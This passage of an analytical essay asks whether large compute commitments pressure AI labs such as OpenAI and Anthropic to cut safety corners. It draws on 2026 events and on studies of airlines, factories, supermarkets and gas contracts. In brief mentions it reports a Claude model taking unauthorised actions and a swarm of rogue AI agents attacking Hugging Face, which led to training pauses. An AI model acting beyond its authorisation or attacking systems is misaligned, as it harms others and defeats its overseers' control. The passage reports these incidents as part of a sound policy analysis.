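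If the report is right, Friar's worry is the most direct sign that anyone running a lab has felt pressure from the compute bill. The executives who speak in public blame rivals for the pressure. Her response also seems to differ from the one critics describe. She and other executives tried to control costs and run the business with more discipline, and OpenAI began dropping what The Prompt's *OpenAI’s Missed Targets Rattle Investors* (2026) calls "side quests". A finance chief can respond to a large bill by buying less, which does not make any launch riskier. Her reported remarks don't show what pressure fell on the people who decide when a model is ready.

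### OpenAI's conduct before and after February

Judging by version numbers, which are a crude measure, OpenAI does not appear to have slowed its releases. It went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.2 in December, two steps in four months. It released another coding model on 5 February 2026, two weeks before the lower target became public, and had reached GPT-5.6 by July. If it released every version in between, it took four steps in about seven months, or slightly less than two months per step, compared with two months before.

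Testing is harder to compare before and after the cut. Reports that testers were given days instead of the months they once had date from April 2025, long before the cut. The clearest sign of extra care afterward was the preview for trusted partners in July 2026, but the US government requested it, so it cannot be attributed to the smaller compute plan. The break-in at Hugging Face that month does not suggest that the company had become more cautious in the spring.

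OpenAI had loosened its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. If pressure to pay its bills had driven that change, OpenAI might have restored the stricter rule once the pressure eased, but it did not. Its grade in the July AI Safety Index also fell slightly, which doesn't suggest extra caution.

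Advertising is the choice most likely to depend on what a company owes, and the order of events at first supports the critics. OpenAI decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT when it had headline commitments of $1.4 trillion. Friar defended the decision in January 2026 by saying that people close to a purchase find relevant options useful, and the company had begun testing by February. But OpenAI didn't drop or shrink the advertising business after it lowered its plan. By August advertisements were earning $1 billion a year, according to Sacra, a research firm that tracks private companies. That is about 2.5% of the $40 billion annual rate that OpenAI's total revenue had reached in July. OpenAI also released new products for businesses that summer, and it had good commercial reasons to sell both these and advertisements, whatever it owed.

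Friar's January essay gives a different account of why OpenAI wants more revenue. She describes a cycle in which computing produces better models, better models bring customers, and customers pay for more computing. As evidence she cites OpenAI's capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, and its annual revenue rate, which rose from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in each of the three years. She concludes that more compute would have brought more revenue sooner. The figures fit that conclusion, but they would look the same if customers had come first and OpenAI had bought just enough machines to serve them. Either way, a company that expects to keep growing has a reason to sell more and sign more compute deals, even if it is under no pressure to pay for earlier ones.

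### Why an unchanged pace is weak evidence

OpenAI cut its announced plan by more than half and kept launching, selling and testing much as before. This is weaker evidence against the critics than it first appears, because their claim is about money that a lab must pay, and OpenAI probably owed as much in March as it had in January. The large contracts it had signed with Oracle and Microsoft before the cut remained in force, so the cut probably gave it no new reason to be patient.

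The other explanations also predict little change after a cut of this kind. Leaders who expect powerful AI soon would be as keen as before, and Altman's reported efforts to buy more compute suggest that he was. A lab that hurries because of its rivals would have had reason to keep hurrying when Anthropic signed for more than $100 billion with Amazon in April. A company that had announced $1.4 trillion to impress investors could lower the figure once it stopped impressing them, without changing anything else. Since all these explanations predict what happened, the episode barely helps to choose between them.

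The pressure on OpenAI may also have grown while its plan shrank. Suppose the invented lab owes 45. If it waits, it earns 85 and keeps 40. If it launches at once, it has a 70% chance of keeping 55 and otherwise goes bankrupt, so launching is worth an average of 38.5 to its owners, and the lab waits. Now suppose it loses customers and will earn 20 less whether it waits or launches, but cuts its bill by 10, to 35. Waiting now earns 65 and leaves 30. Launching has a 70% chance of earning 80 and leaving 45, which is worth an average of 31.5. The lab now launches at once, though it owes less than before.

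| | Before the slump | After the slump |
|---|---|---|
| Compute bill | 45 | 35 |
| Owners' return from waiting | 40 | 30 |
| Owners' expected return from launching now | 38.5 | 31.5 |
| Better choice for the owners | Wait | Launch |

The owners' choice depends on the bill relative to what the lab can expect to earn. If expected earnings fall by 1, the bill at which that choice changes also falls by 1, so the lab would have had to cut its bill by more than 15 to stay patient. OpenAI may have been in a similar position in the spring of 2026. It had given up some future capacity, but its sales were below target, and its finance chief was reportedly unsure that it could pay for future contracts.

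OpenAI's forecasts of its cash needs are a better guide to this pressure than its total for compute. In May it expected to spend $305 billion more than it took in from 2026 through 2030. By July it had lowered that to $278 billion, even though its planned spending on compute had gone up, because, Stan explains, partners were financing much of the construction. The announced compute total fell in February, when sales were about to disappoint, and rose in July, when the expected cash shortfall was shrinking, so both times it moved in the opposite direction to the pressure on OpenAI.

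OpenAI still has a large shortage, $278 billion over five years, so it must raise about $56 billion a year from investors or lenders. Its latest funding round as of April raised about $110 billion. Tom's Hardware reported that some analysts then thought OpenAI could run out of money by the middle of 2027. Anthropic had almost twice the money it needed for its next year of compute before it sold any shares to the public. If a lack of cash makes any lab launch early, it is more likely to be OpenAI than Anthropic.

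OpenAI's revenue in 2026 gives a rough test of whether weak sales made it hurry. If they did, it should have hurried most in the spring and relaxed in the summer. Quarterly revenue rose only from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion in the first half of the year, according to Sacra, and then jumped to an annual rate of $40 billion in July. But Friar reportedly credited the July growth to the GPT-5.6 models, the coding agent Codex and a product for office work, according to 0dev's *OpenAI Reports Surge in July Revenue Amid Intense Competition and IPO Preparations*, a brief summary that warns of possible errors in its own figures. The higher revenue came from the launches, so it could not have slowed them down. A lab struggling to pay its suppliers would have launched such products as soon as it could, but so would a lab losing programmers to Anthropic, and the Journal had named that loss as the reason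 for the missed targets.

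## A slowdown under heavy commitments: Anthropic in November 2026

OpenAI cut its announced spending plan in 2026 and kept launching at much the same pace. In November, by contrast, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of obligations, the highest total it has disclosed, and announced that it had postponed training its next model. If large bills stop labs from being careful, Anthropic should have found it hardest to slow down then. But Anthropic's decision is only good evidence against the critics if it gave something up by slowing down and the bills were hard to pay at the time.

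### The order of events

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. It signed its biggest contracts later, starting with Amazon's in April. According to inter.capital, Amazon agreed in return to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, with $20 billion of that tied to milestones. If the milestones are commercial, as some of Google's conditions are, they give Anthropic another reason to keep growing.

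Anthropic first slowed down under these contracts in the summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI had already disclosed a similar pause.

| Date (2026) | Contracts and money | Pace and safety |
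|---|---|---|
| February | Raised $30 billion from investors | Dropped its pledge to pause on its own |
| April | Signed with Amazon, and for Google chips from 2027 | |
| May | Agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month | |
| Summer | | Paused some training for several weeks after incidents |
| 12 September | | Amodei's first essay on pacing; Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators |
| September and October | Expanded the SpaceX deal to as much as $120.5 billion | Released Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |
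| 9 November | | Released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | Reported $900.9 billion of obligations, with $70.7 billion due within a year | |
| 19 November | Raised about $81 billion in its share sale | |
| 30 November | | Announced the training delay and other measures |

Anthropic therefore loosened its written policy before it signed its largest contracts, and slowed down twice after signing them. Under a simple version of the critics' claim, we would expect the opposite. But the company did not bring back its old policy in November. The February pledge had committed it in advance, whereas Amodei, according to Parekh, described the new steps as experiments, so Anthropic can end them at any time.

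Amodei's beliefs had also changed. He wrote in his September essay that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks by studying them. By September 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. Anthropic's bills grew over the same months, so if bills had been the stronger influence, the company should have sped up.

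### What Anthropic did, and why

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced several measures. The best known is a delay to pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then.

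Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. It limited internal use of one frontier model while it did more testing, according to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

Under a third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

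The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment, security and similar work, after moving dozens in recent months. Parekh adds that those now moving include several of the most senior leaders of capabilities research.

Amodei's main reason for the delay was to improve the new model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

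His rivals had given him some reason to think he would not be slowing down alone. Parekh recalls that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Nadella endorsed the September essay within hours. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that labs would not pass until they could monitor and understand their models well enough, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If competition makes labs hurry, a lab should find it easier to slow down when its rivals are talking about doing the same.

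The measures affected research much more than sales, as one would expect from a lab worried about its bills. Customers kept every model they already had, and only the release pause held back something Anthropic might have sold. But Amodei thinks the greatest danger comes from AI speeding up AI research, so he would have had a reason to restrict research even if Anthropic had owed nothing.

### What six weeks of bills come to

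EconoTimes reported that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for the 12 months after 30 September 2026. That is about $1.36 billion a week, or $8.2 billion over six weeks. Postponing a training run saves almost none of this, because Anthropic must pay its cloud suppliers minimum amounts whether or not it uses the machines.

The actual bill for these six weeks is probably lower, because payments rise as suppliers deliver more capacity. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or $4.6 billion per six weeks. (The sum due within a year was $69.8 billion in the 2 November filing, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), and rose by $0.9 billion in eight days.)

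Even $8.2 billion is only about 3.5% of the roughly $235 billion that Anthropic had after its share sale, including the $26 billion of stock that its suppliers agreed to buy. Anthropic would have owed the $8.2 billion even if pretraining had started on time. The delay wasted only the part that paid for machines that would otherwise have been training the new model and instead sat idle.

### How many machines would stand idle

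A statement on 4 December by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, helps to estimate that amount. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published data on how the company's models had improved in pretraining. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. That is far fewer than outsiders had assumed. The figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

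Suppose a rented AI chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour. (Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, can do about 10^15 at its peak.) Training a model with 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $170 million, or 2% of the six-week bill. At double the hourly price, the share would be 4%.

The delayed model is probably much larger. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training costs and replied in the same thread, pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so the biggest ones may have used more. He guessed that the postponed run would take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, 15 times Kaplan's figure. At the same prices, the whole run would cost about $2.6 billion. If it lasted three months, the first six weeks would cost about $1.2 billion.

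| What Anthropic pays for | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Six weeks of obligations, at the average for the year | $8.2 billion |
| Six weeks of computing, at the third quarter's rate | $4.6 billion |
| Six weeks of a pretraining run of the size Nesov guesses | $1.2 billion |
| The whole of a training run at Kaplan's upper figure | $0.17 billion |

If Nesov is right, the delay freed machines worth about 15% of the average six-week bill, or about a quarter of the lower estimate. Anthropic had other uses for them, since its customers were running into usage limits and it had not paused its smaller-scale research. Amodei wrote in a footnote, quoted by Rojas, that this research would "make up some (but far from all) of the delay".

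That other research is probably large. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research in the first half of 2026. Ten models at Kaplan's upper figure would account for less than a fifth of that, so most of the money probably went on experiments, larger models and runs that never led to a product. A lab can postpone its most prominent training run and still keep nearly all its machines busy.

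Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures. A second snapshot covering December could show outsiders whether the freed capacity went to customers, to safety work or back into making models more capable.

### Two or three days

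The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the compute reallocation proposal, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A 42-day delay would therefore set Anthropic back by about 5% to 7% of the delay's length.

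The estimate is so small mainly because research continues. Labs can also improve a model a great deal without a new pretraining run. In Kaplan's data, as Faisal reports them, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining. Yet their scores on a combined measure of ability rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Much of this kind of gain comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Anthropic could keep improving its existing models this way.

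Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was rapidly improving itself, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The group wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible, so it has a reason to present voluntary steps as too small. But it called the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and praised Amodei for publishing his views.

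If these estimates are roughly right, Anthropic kept most of its speed. Even a company that badly needed revenue from its next model could have accepted a delay of two or three days. The training delay is therefore a weak test of whether compute bills prevent a lab from slowing down.

### Was Anthropic going to wait anyway?

Some readers suspected there had been no real delay. Labs don't pretrain frontier models continuously, because after each run they spend months on reinforcement learning and testing. In a reply to StanislavKrym's LessWrong post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now use its machines for the next stage "as part of a natural cycle".

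Data that Anthropic published four days later make this more plausible. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had improved sharply in pretraining and scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. A lab with such a new model has plenty of work to do on it. Nesov thinks that the postponed run was for a bigger model designed for 2027 hardware. If so, a January start might have suited Anthropic's engineers as well.

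However, Amodei wrote that the company had moved the run from November, which implies it had planned to start then. Jacob Young, another commenter, argued that if this were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. Anthropic also has outside evaluators with access similar to its employees', and it became a listed company 11 days before the announcement, so shareholders could sue over a false statement. Amodei's account is probably true. Still, the delay may have been real but set Anthropic back little because the company was busy with the November model, and outsiders can't tell how much of the six weeks it would have lost to other causes.

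The staff moves are harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. Anthropic would have needed many of its pretraining and reinforcement learning specialists to finish the November model, and more than 100 people are now moving from teams that do such work to other projects.

### The case that it was costly

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the same discussion, the commenter RogerDearnaley cited all the measures, especially moving researchers to safety work, as evidence of real sacrifice. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimated the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now forgoes about as much progress as a twelve-week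 delay would have then.

At the third-quarter rate that Rijo reported, Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion in revenue every six weeks. If, hypothetically, the next model would raise revenue by a fifth, launching it six weeks late would lose Anthropic about $1.6 billion. The loss would come in 2027, when the model would have launched, so the delay did not make the bills of late 2026 harder to pay. The loss could also be larger if a rival launched first and took customers who don't return.

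The release pause may cost more, because it applies to models that already exist. The November model could probably have won customers or higher prices, and a lab that badly needed cash would have been eager to sell it. But Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, so customers already had new models to buy. It also lacked the capacity to serve everyone who wanted its existing models. The lost revenue depends on how long the filters take to improve, and Anthropic has not given a date.

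Amodei also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but said that at other times it does not. He added that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic's decisions in ways that are not obvious from outside. Because Anthropic chooses which examples of restraint to announce, one more shouldn't change anyone's view of its motives very much.

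### How investors reacted

Investors did not punish Anthropic for slowing down. Its shares had dipped below the $83 offering price the week before, Parekh notes, but on 30 November they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, ABC News reported. That day's rise of $14.57 a share would have added about $27 billion to the value of Amazon's convertible notes, more than three times what Anthropic owed all its suppliers for the six weeks.

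One day's rise in the share price is poor evidence about the cost of the delay. Investors may have concluded that the delay would cost Anthropic little, or they may have thought that a more careful Anthropic was less likely to suffer an accident or a government ban. Some of the rise may also have been unrelated to the essay, since the shares had been trading for only 11 days and their price was volatile.

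The rise matters more for the argument about bankruptcy. In the invented example, whether a lab gambled depended on whether investors would fund it while it waited. Anthropic's investors looked willing, at least for six weeks, and the company did not need them because it had already raised its money. Lotz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the essay came less than two weeks after the shares began trading, so a sceptic could say that Anthropic announced its restraint once it was safe to do so. But Anthropic could have afforded the same delay before the share sale, when it already had enough money to pay six weeks of bills many times over.

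### Did the bills limit how far it went?

Anthropic's obligations did not prevent it from slowing down. They probably did not limit the length of the delay either, because the company could have paid for a much longer one. Amodei's stated reasons for not stopping altogether did not depend on the company having debts. He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that he believed it could be built safely.

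Lifland's group thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, and that this probably requires an agreement with China. If Anthropic alone stopped improving its products, and its revenue stayed at the third quarter's rate of $68 billion a year until the end of 2030, it would take in about $289 billion over those four and a quarter years. With the $235 billion it had after the share sale, it would have $524 billion to cover $451.6 billion of obligations. That would leave about $17 billion a year for staff and everything else.

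If customers left for better models and revenue was a quarter lower on average, nothing would remain. Anthropic could end some contracts early and ask suppliers for more time, but a long slowdown would still be much easier if its rivals slowed down too.

The obligations could therefore rule out a long slowdown by Anthropic alone while having almost no effect on a six-week delay. They may also have influenced the company's choice of restraints, which it can reverse and which took nothing away from its paying customers. A lab with large bills would choose such restraints, but so would a lab watching its rivals, or one whose chief executive was not yet sure how much caution was enough.

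## Studies of fixed obligations and executive beliefs in other industries

Ideally, a test of whether a shortage of money makes companies careless would take two identical companies, give one of them extra cash at random, and compare their accidents afterwards. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) describes this experiment and why it is hard to approximate with real data, since companies that are short of money also differ in other ways. AI labs are especially hard to study because there are few of them and they have had very large contracts for only a year or two. Airlines, factories and supermarkets have much longer records, which economists have used to try to separate the effect of money from the effect of managers.

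### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) in the year before. She used the earlier year because accidents are expensive and would lower profits in the year they happened. She also controlled for flight length, the risks of flying in Alaska and abroad, and changes that affected every airline at once, such as better aircraft.

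A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. An airline making 200,000 flights a year would have had about one fewer accident every 20 years. The estimate is imprecise. If margins and accidents were unrelated, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 7% of the time.

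Permanent differences in managers' skill can't explain the link between airlines' profits and their safety. Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average, which removes such differences, and the link became stronger. In the Chinese company data, the same kind of comparison made the link between AI talk and AI investment disappear. But Rose's comparison doesn't rule out the effects of a new manager or a change in a manager's views. If a new chief executive wasted money and also neglected maintenance, the airline's record would still show falling profits followed by accidents.

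Rose's operating margin measures profit before interest, so it shows how well an airline's business was doing, not how much the airline owed. When she added a measure of how easily airlines could pay their interest, the results were inconsistent.

The link between profits and accidents was strongest at small airlines, while the six largest, including American, Delta and United, showed no clear relation. Rose suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air-safety regulator, may have watched the big airlines more closely, or that they could raise money more easily. Leading AI labs can also raise money easily, but they are freer to decide how careful to be, as the small airlines may have been, because no American regulator has powers over AI models comparable to the FAA's over airlines.

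A later study complicates the idea that poorer airlines are more dangerous. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. Madsen doubted that anyone consciously cut safety spending to hit a target. If his result applied to AI labs, the most worrying bill would be one that a lab could barely pay, and the most worrying revenue target would be one that it had almost reached. Google can attach revenue targets to some of its funding for Anthropic.

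Accidents are rare, so other economists have studied everyday lapses in service. Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more bags and had fewer flights arrive on time. They also found that bankruptcy affected quality differently from distress. An American airline can keep flying while it is bankrupt, and the court stops most creditors from collecting, so its managers may face a different kind of pressure before bankruptcy than during it. Phillips and Sertsios adjusted for the possibility that bad service causes distress by driving passengers to other airlines.

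### Factories whose owners gained or lost cash

Cohn and Wardlaw matched American government records of injuries at about 25,000 workplaces from 2002 to 2009 to the finances of the 2,251 companies that owned them. An increase of about 22 percentage points in a company's debt as a share of its assets was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year. That is a bigger difference than earlier researchers had found for safety inspections that ended in a fine.

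Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time and allowed for trends in its industry and state. Debt in the years before predicted injuries, but debt in the years after did not, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing. Injuries were also linked to cash, but that link vanished when they compared each workplace with itself, so it probably came from lasting differences between companies. They warn that even the result for debt is not strong evidence that debt causes injuries, since a company decides how much to borrow.

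They therefore looked for events that changed a company's cash for reasons unrelated to how safe its factories were, and found three. Companies affected by one event were hardly more or less likely to be affected by the others, so the three can serve as separate tests. The table gives the effect on injuries of a change in yearly cash flow equal to about 15% of a company's assets.

| Event | Who gained or lost cash | Effect on injuries | Main weakness |
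|---|---|---|---|
| A one-off cut in 2004 in the tax on profits brought home, from 35% to 5.25% | Companies with foreign profits gained | 8.7% fewer after a gain | In one of two statistical models, the effect became too uncertain to rely on when they compared only workplaces in the same industry |
| The credit freeze of 2007 and 2008 | Companies with a lot of debt falling due just then lost | 11.9% more after a loss | Injuries at the two groups of workplaces were already moving differently before the crisis |
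| Swings in the oil price, 2002 to 2009 | Oil companies' other businesses, such as factories, gained when oil rose | 8.4% fewer after a gain | Only 150 workplaces, belonging to 19 companies |

These events separate the effects of a company's finances from those of its management better than a comparison of debts does, because a rise in the price of oil does not make a careless manager careful. In the tax and oil cases, companies with more debt responded more strongly. Each event has a weakness, but a rival explanation would have to fit all three.

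Cohn and Wardlaw cite a contrary finding by Filer and Golbe, that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. But they argue that the sample was small, that the study did not compare each company with itself over time, and that a company can cut spending in ways that injure workers without breaking safety rules.

Lenders don't necessarily make a company safer when they gain more control. If a company breaks a condition of its loan, its lenders gain the right to intervene. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces then become more dangerous, because the lenders press for lower costs. In the Brander and Lewis model, by contrast, lenders want a company to take fewer risks than its shareholders do. Both can be true, since lenders want to avoid losing their money, and an injured worker seldom threatens that. An AI lab's lenders might similarly object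 to a launch that could bankrupt the lab, but not to one that mainly endangered other people.

### Debt and empty shelves

Supermarkets may sacrifice quality to save cash. Matsa (2011), in *Running on Empty?*, measured quality by how often shops ran out of goods. He used data from the government's consumer price survey, whose staff visit the same shops every month and note missing items. According to Kellogg Insight's *Missing in Aisle 5*, chains that borrowed heavily ran out of items 8% to 9% more often.

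Safeway borrowed heavily in 1986 and cut its inventory by $75 million within two years. Matsa estimates that the cut saved $19 million a year but reduced long-run profits by about $68 million, because some customers who found gaps on the shelves began shopping elsewhere. The debt thus pushed Safeway towards a saving that hurt its shareholders in the long run. A lab would make a similar mistake if, to meet its compute commitments, it rushed out a model that drove customers away.

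Safeway's loans paid for a buyout, so the company got new owners along with its new debt, and a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate their effects. Other buyouts had the opposite result. In *Is Private Equity Good for Consumers?*, Fracassi, Previtero and Sheen found that products became more widely available after private-equity firms bought the companies that made them, while prices rose by less than 1%. The effect was stronger for companies that had been privately held, which suggests that the new owners gave them easier access to money. Buyouts usually add debt, so new debt need not lower quality if the owner is also willing to invest.

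Two other studies suggest that debt matters mainly when a company is short of money. Bernini, Guillou and Bellone (2013) studied 6,229 French exporters and found that those with more debt sold lower-quality goods, but only if they couldn't cover their current expenses from their own resources. Dionne and colleagues, whom Cohn and Wardlaw cite, found some evidence that debt affected airline accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than they owned. Similarly, the invented lab changed its choice only when its bill passed 50. An average over many healthy companies could therefore hide a large effect at a few weak ones.

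### Gas pipelines that promised to buy too much

The closest parallels to compute contracts are the long take-or-pay contracts that American pipeline companies signed with natural gas producers in the 1970s and 1980s. When demand fell, many of the companies could not sell all the gas they had agreed to buy.

Masten and Crocker (1985), in *Efficient adaptation in long-term contracts*, explain why a take-or-pay contract can make sense. Suppose a pipeline has agreed to pay 3 for each unit of gas, but its customers will pay only 1, and the producer could sell the gas elsewhere for 2. The gas should go to the other buyer. The pipeline would lose 2 on each unit it took, so if the contract charges it 1 for each unit it refuses, it will refuse, and the producer will still get 3 in total (1 from the pipeline and 2 from the other buyer). But if the charge is 2.70, the pipeline will take the gas even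 though the other buyer would pay more for it than the pipeline's customers.

A charge for refusing delivery can therefore be too high as well as too low. Anthropic must pay Google for any shortfall in its spending in full, which is like a charge of 3 in this example. Unless Anthropic can resell the time, it will keep using machines worth little to it, even if another company needs them more.

Hubbard and Weiner, in *Regulation and long-term contracting in US natural gas markets*, find that take-or-pay terms, which require a buyer to pay for a set amount of gas whether or not it takes it, would probably appear in any gas market where the future is uncertain. But Masten and Crocker argue that regulation made the terms too strict. For years the government had capped the price of gas that crossed state lines, which caused shortages. Pipelines that could not offer producers a higher price competed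 by promising to pay for larger amounts. *Take or Pay Provisions in Producer Gas Sales Contracts*, a chapter for lawyers, calls such a clause "an evil best avoided", which a pipeline would accept only to secure the reserves it needed.

Broadman and Toman (1986), in *Non-Price Provisions in Long-Term Natural Gas Contracts*, also trace the rigid terms of the 1970s to unmet demand from the years of price control. A compute shortage could similarly let suppliers insist on strict terms with AI labs. It also gives labs a reason to hurry, so it could cause both the strict contracts and the haste.

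When demand for gas fell in the 1980s, the pipelines' liabilities grew faster than they could settle them. By the end of 1985 they had reached settlements worth $3.5 billion but still faced claims of about $6.5 billion. Roughly a fifth of the remaining claims had gone to court or court-ordered arbitration. Estimates suggested that another $7.2 billion would build up in 1986. Canadian producers, who were losing sales in the United States, made some concessions early and more after pressure from the American government.

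Those totals show that take-or-pay bills can be negotiated when a whole industry can't pay them, but that negotiation can take years while new liabilities keep arriving. They do not give the share of each claim that the pipelines finally paid, because a settlement could also change the price or volume of future gas. In 1987 the federal regulator allowed pipelines that absorbed part of their settlement costs to recover much of the rest from customers. Even so, Columbia Gas, one of the largest pipeline companies, went bankrupt in 1991 over contracts to buy gas above the market price.

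AI labs could not count on that kind of help, because their customers can leave. But their suppliers have a stronger reason to settle quickly than gas producers do, because an idle AI chip loses value as better ones come out, while unsold gas stays in the ground and may be worth more later.

The gas contracts also bear on the proposal to limit the size or length of compute contracts. When the government capped the price of gas, pipelines and producers bargained over other contract terms instead. If a government capped the length of compute contracts, labs might similarly agree to larger payments up front. Masten (1988), in *Minimum Bill Contracts*, doubted that lawmakers should reduce minimum payments for gas, because he thought these payments helped buyers and sellers adapt when demand changed. However, he considered only the interests of buyers and sellers, while people who want to limit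 compute contracts are mainly worried about the effects on everyone else.

### Reading executives' beliefs from their own money

Malmendier and Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, inferred chief executives' beliefs from what they did with their own stock options, since interviews are a poor guide. An executive with an option to buy a $30 share for $10 can make $20 at once by using the option and selling the share. A cautious executive would normally do this long before the option expired, because executives can't sell their options or bet against their own company to protect themselves, and their pay and reputation already depend on how the company does. Malmendier and Tate took a habit of holding on to such options as a sign that the executive overestimated the company's prospects.

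Investment at these executives' companies rose and fell more closely with the cash the business produced. The effect was largest at companies that had to sell shares to fund their plans. Malmendier and Tate argue that overconfident executives think investors undervalue their shares, so they don't like selling them. They spend freely when the company has cash and hold back when it does not.

The same shortage of cash may therefore change one executive's plans a great deal and another's hardly at all, depending on what each believes. Comparing AI labs only by their bills, or only by their leaders' forecasts, would miss this. But the details of the mechanism don't fit AI labs well, because their leaders expect a great deal from the technology and still sell huge amounts of stock.

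Later work has cast some doubt on what the measure captures. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Steven Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compared it with detailed assessments of chief executives' personalities. Executives who held on to their options did tend to have the traits of overconfident people, but they also scored lower on general ability. Investment followed cash more closely under less able executives as well, so some of the apparent effect of belief may have come from poor management.

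Outsiders can now try something similar at Anthropic, since the leaders of listed American companies must report their share dealings within days. Founders often keep shares to stay in control, which makes their choices hard to interpret. Anthropic's founders have less need to keep theirs, because a special share gives them just over half of the votes on most matters.

Even a good measure of this kind would show what leaders expect for their company's shares, not what they expect of the technology. A leader who thought powerful AI was two years away might well sell shares if they also thought the revenue would come late or the government would step in.

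### What carries over to AI labs

The size of these effects doesn't carry over directly to AI labs. In Cohn and Wardlaw's data, a rise in debt equal to 22% of a company's assets was associated with 5.6% more injuries. Anthropic's obligations are almost four times the money it had after its share sale, and are mostly for services it hasn't yet received. An ordinary company with bank debt of four times its assets would already be bankrupt, so the experience of ordinary companies is little guide to a lab whose suppliers expect it to pay out of future growth.

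Growth that fast makes a given bill easier to pay, but it can also cause carelessness. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines, which sell at world prices that no single mine controls. When metal prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially, because time spent on safety now cost more in lost production. When a mine received extra cash but the value of its output did not change, injuries fell, though this effect was smaller than that of a price boom. For a lab with customers waiting, every extra week of testing similarly costs more in lost sales. A lab growing as fast as Anthropic could therefore be under strong pressure to hurry even if it owed nothing.

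The size of a company's obligations matters less than whether investors will keep funding it. The companies in Cohn and Wardlaw's credit-freeze test had borrowed before anyone knew that lenders would stop lending, and they got into trouble when their loans came due. Bernini and colleagues found no harm from debt at exporters that had enough money of their own. Anthropic currently seems to be in that position, but OpenAI has to raise new money every year.

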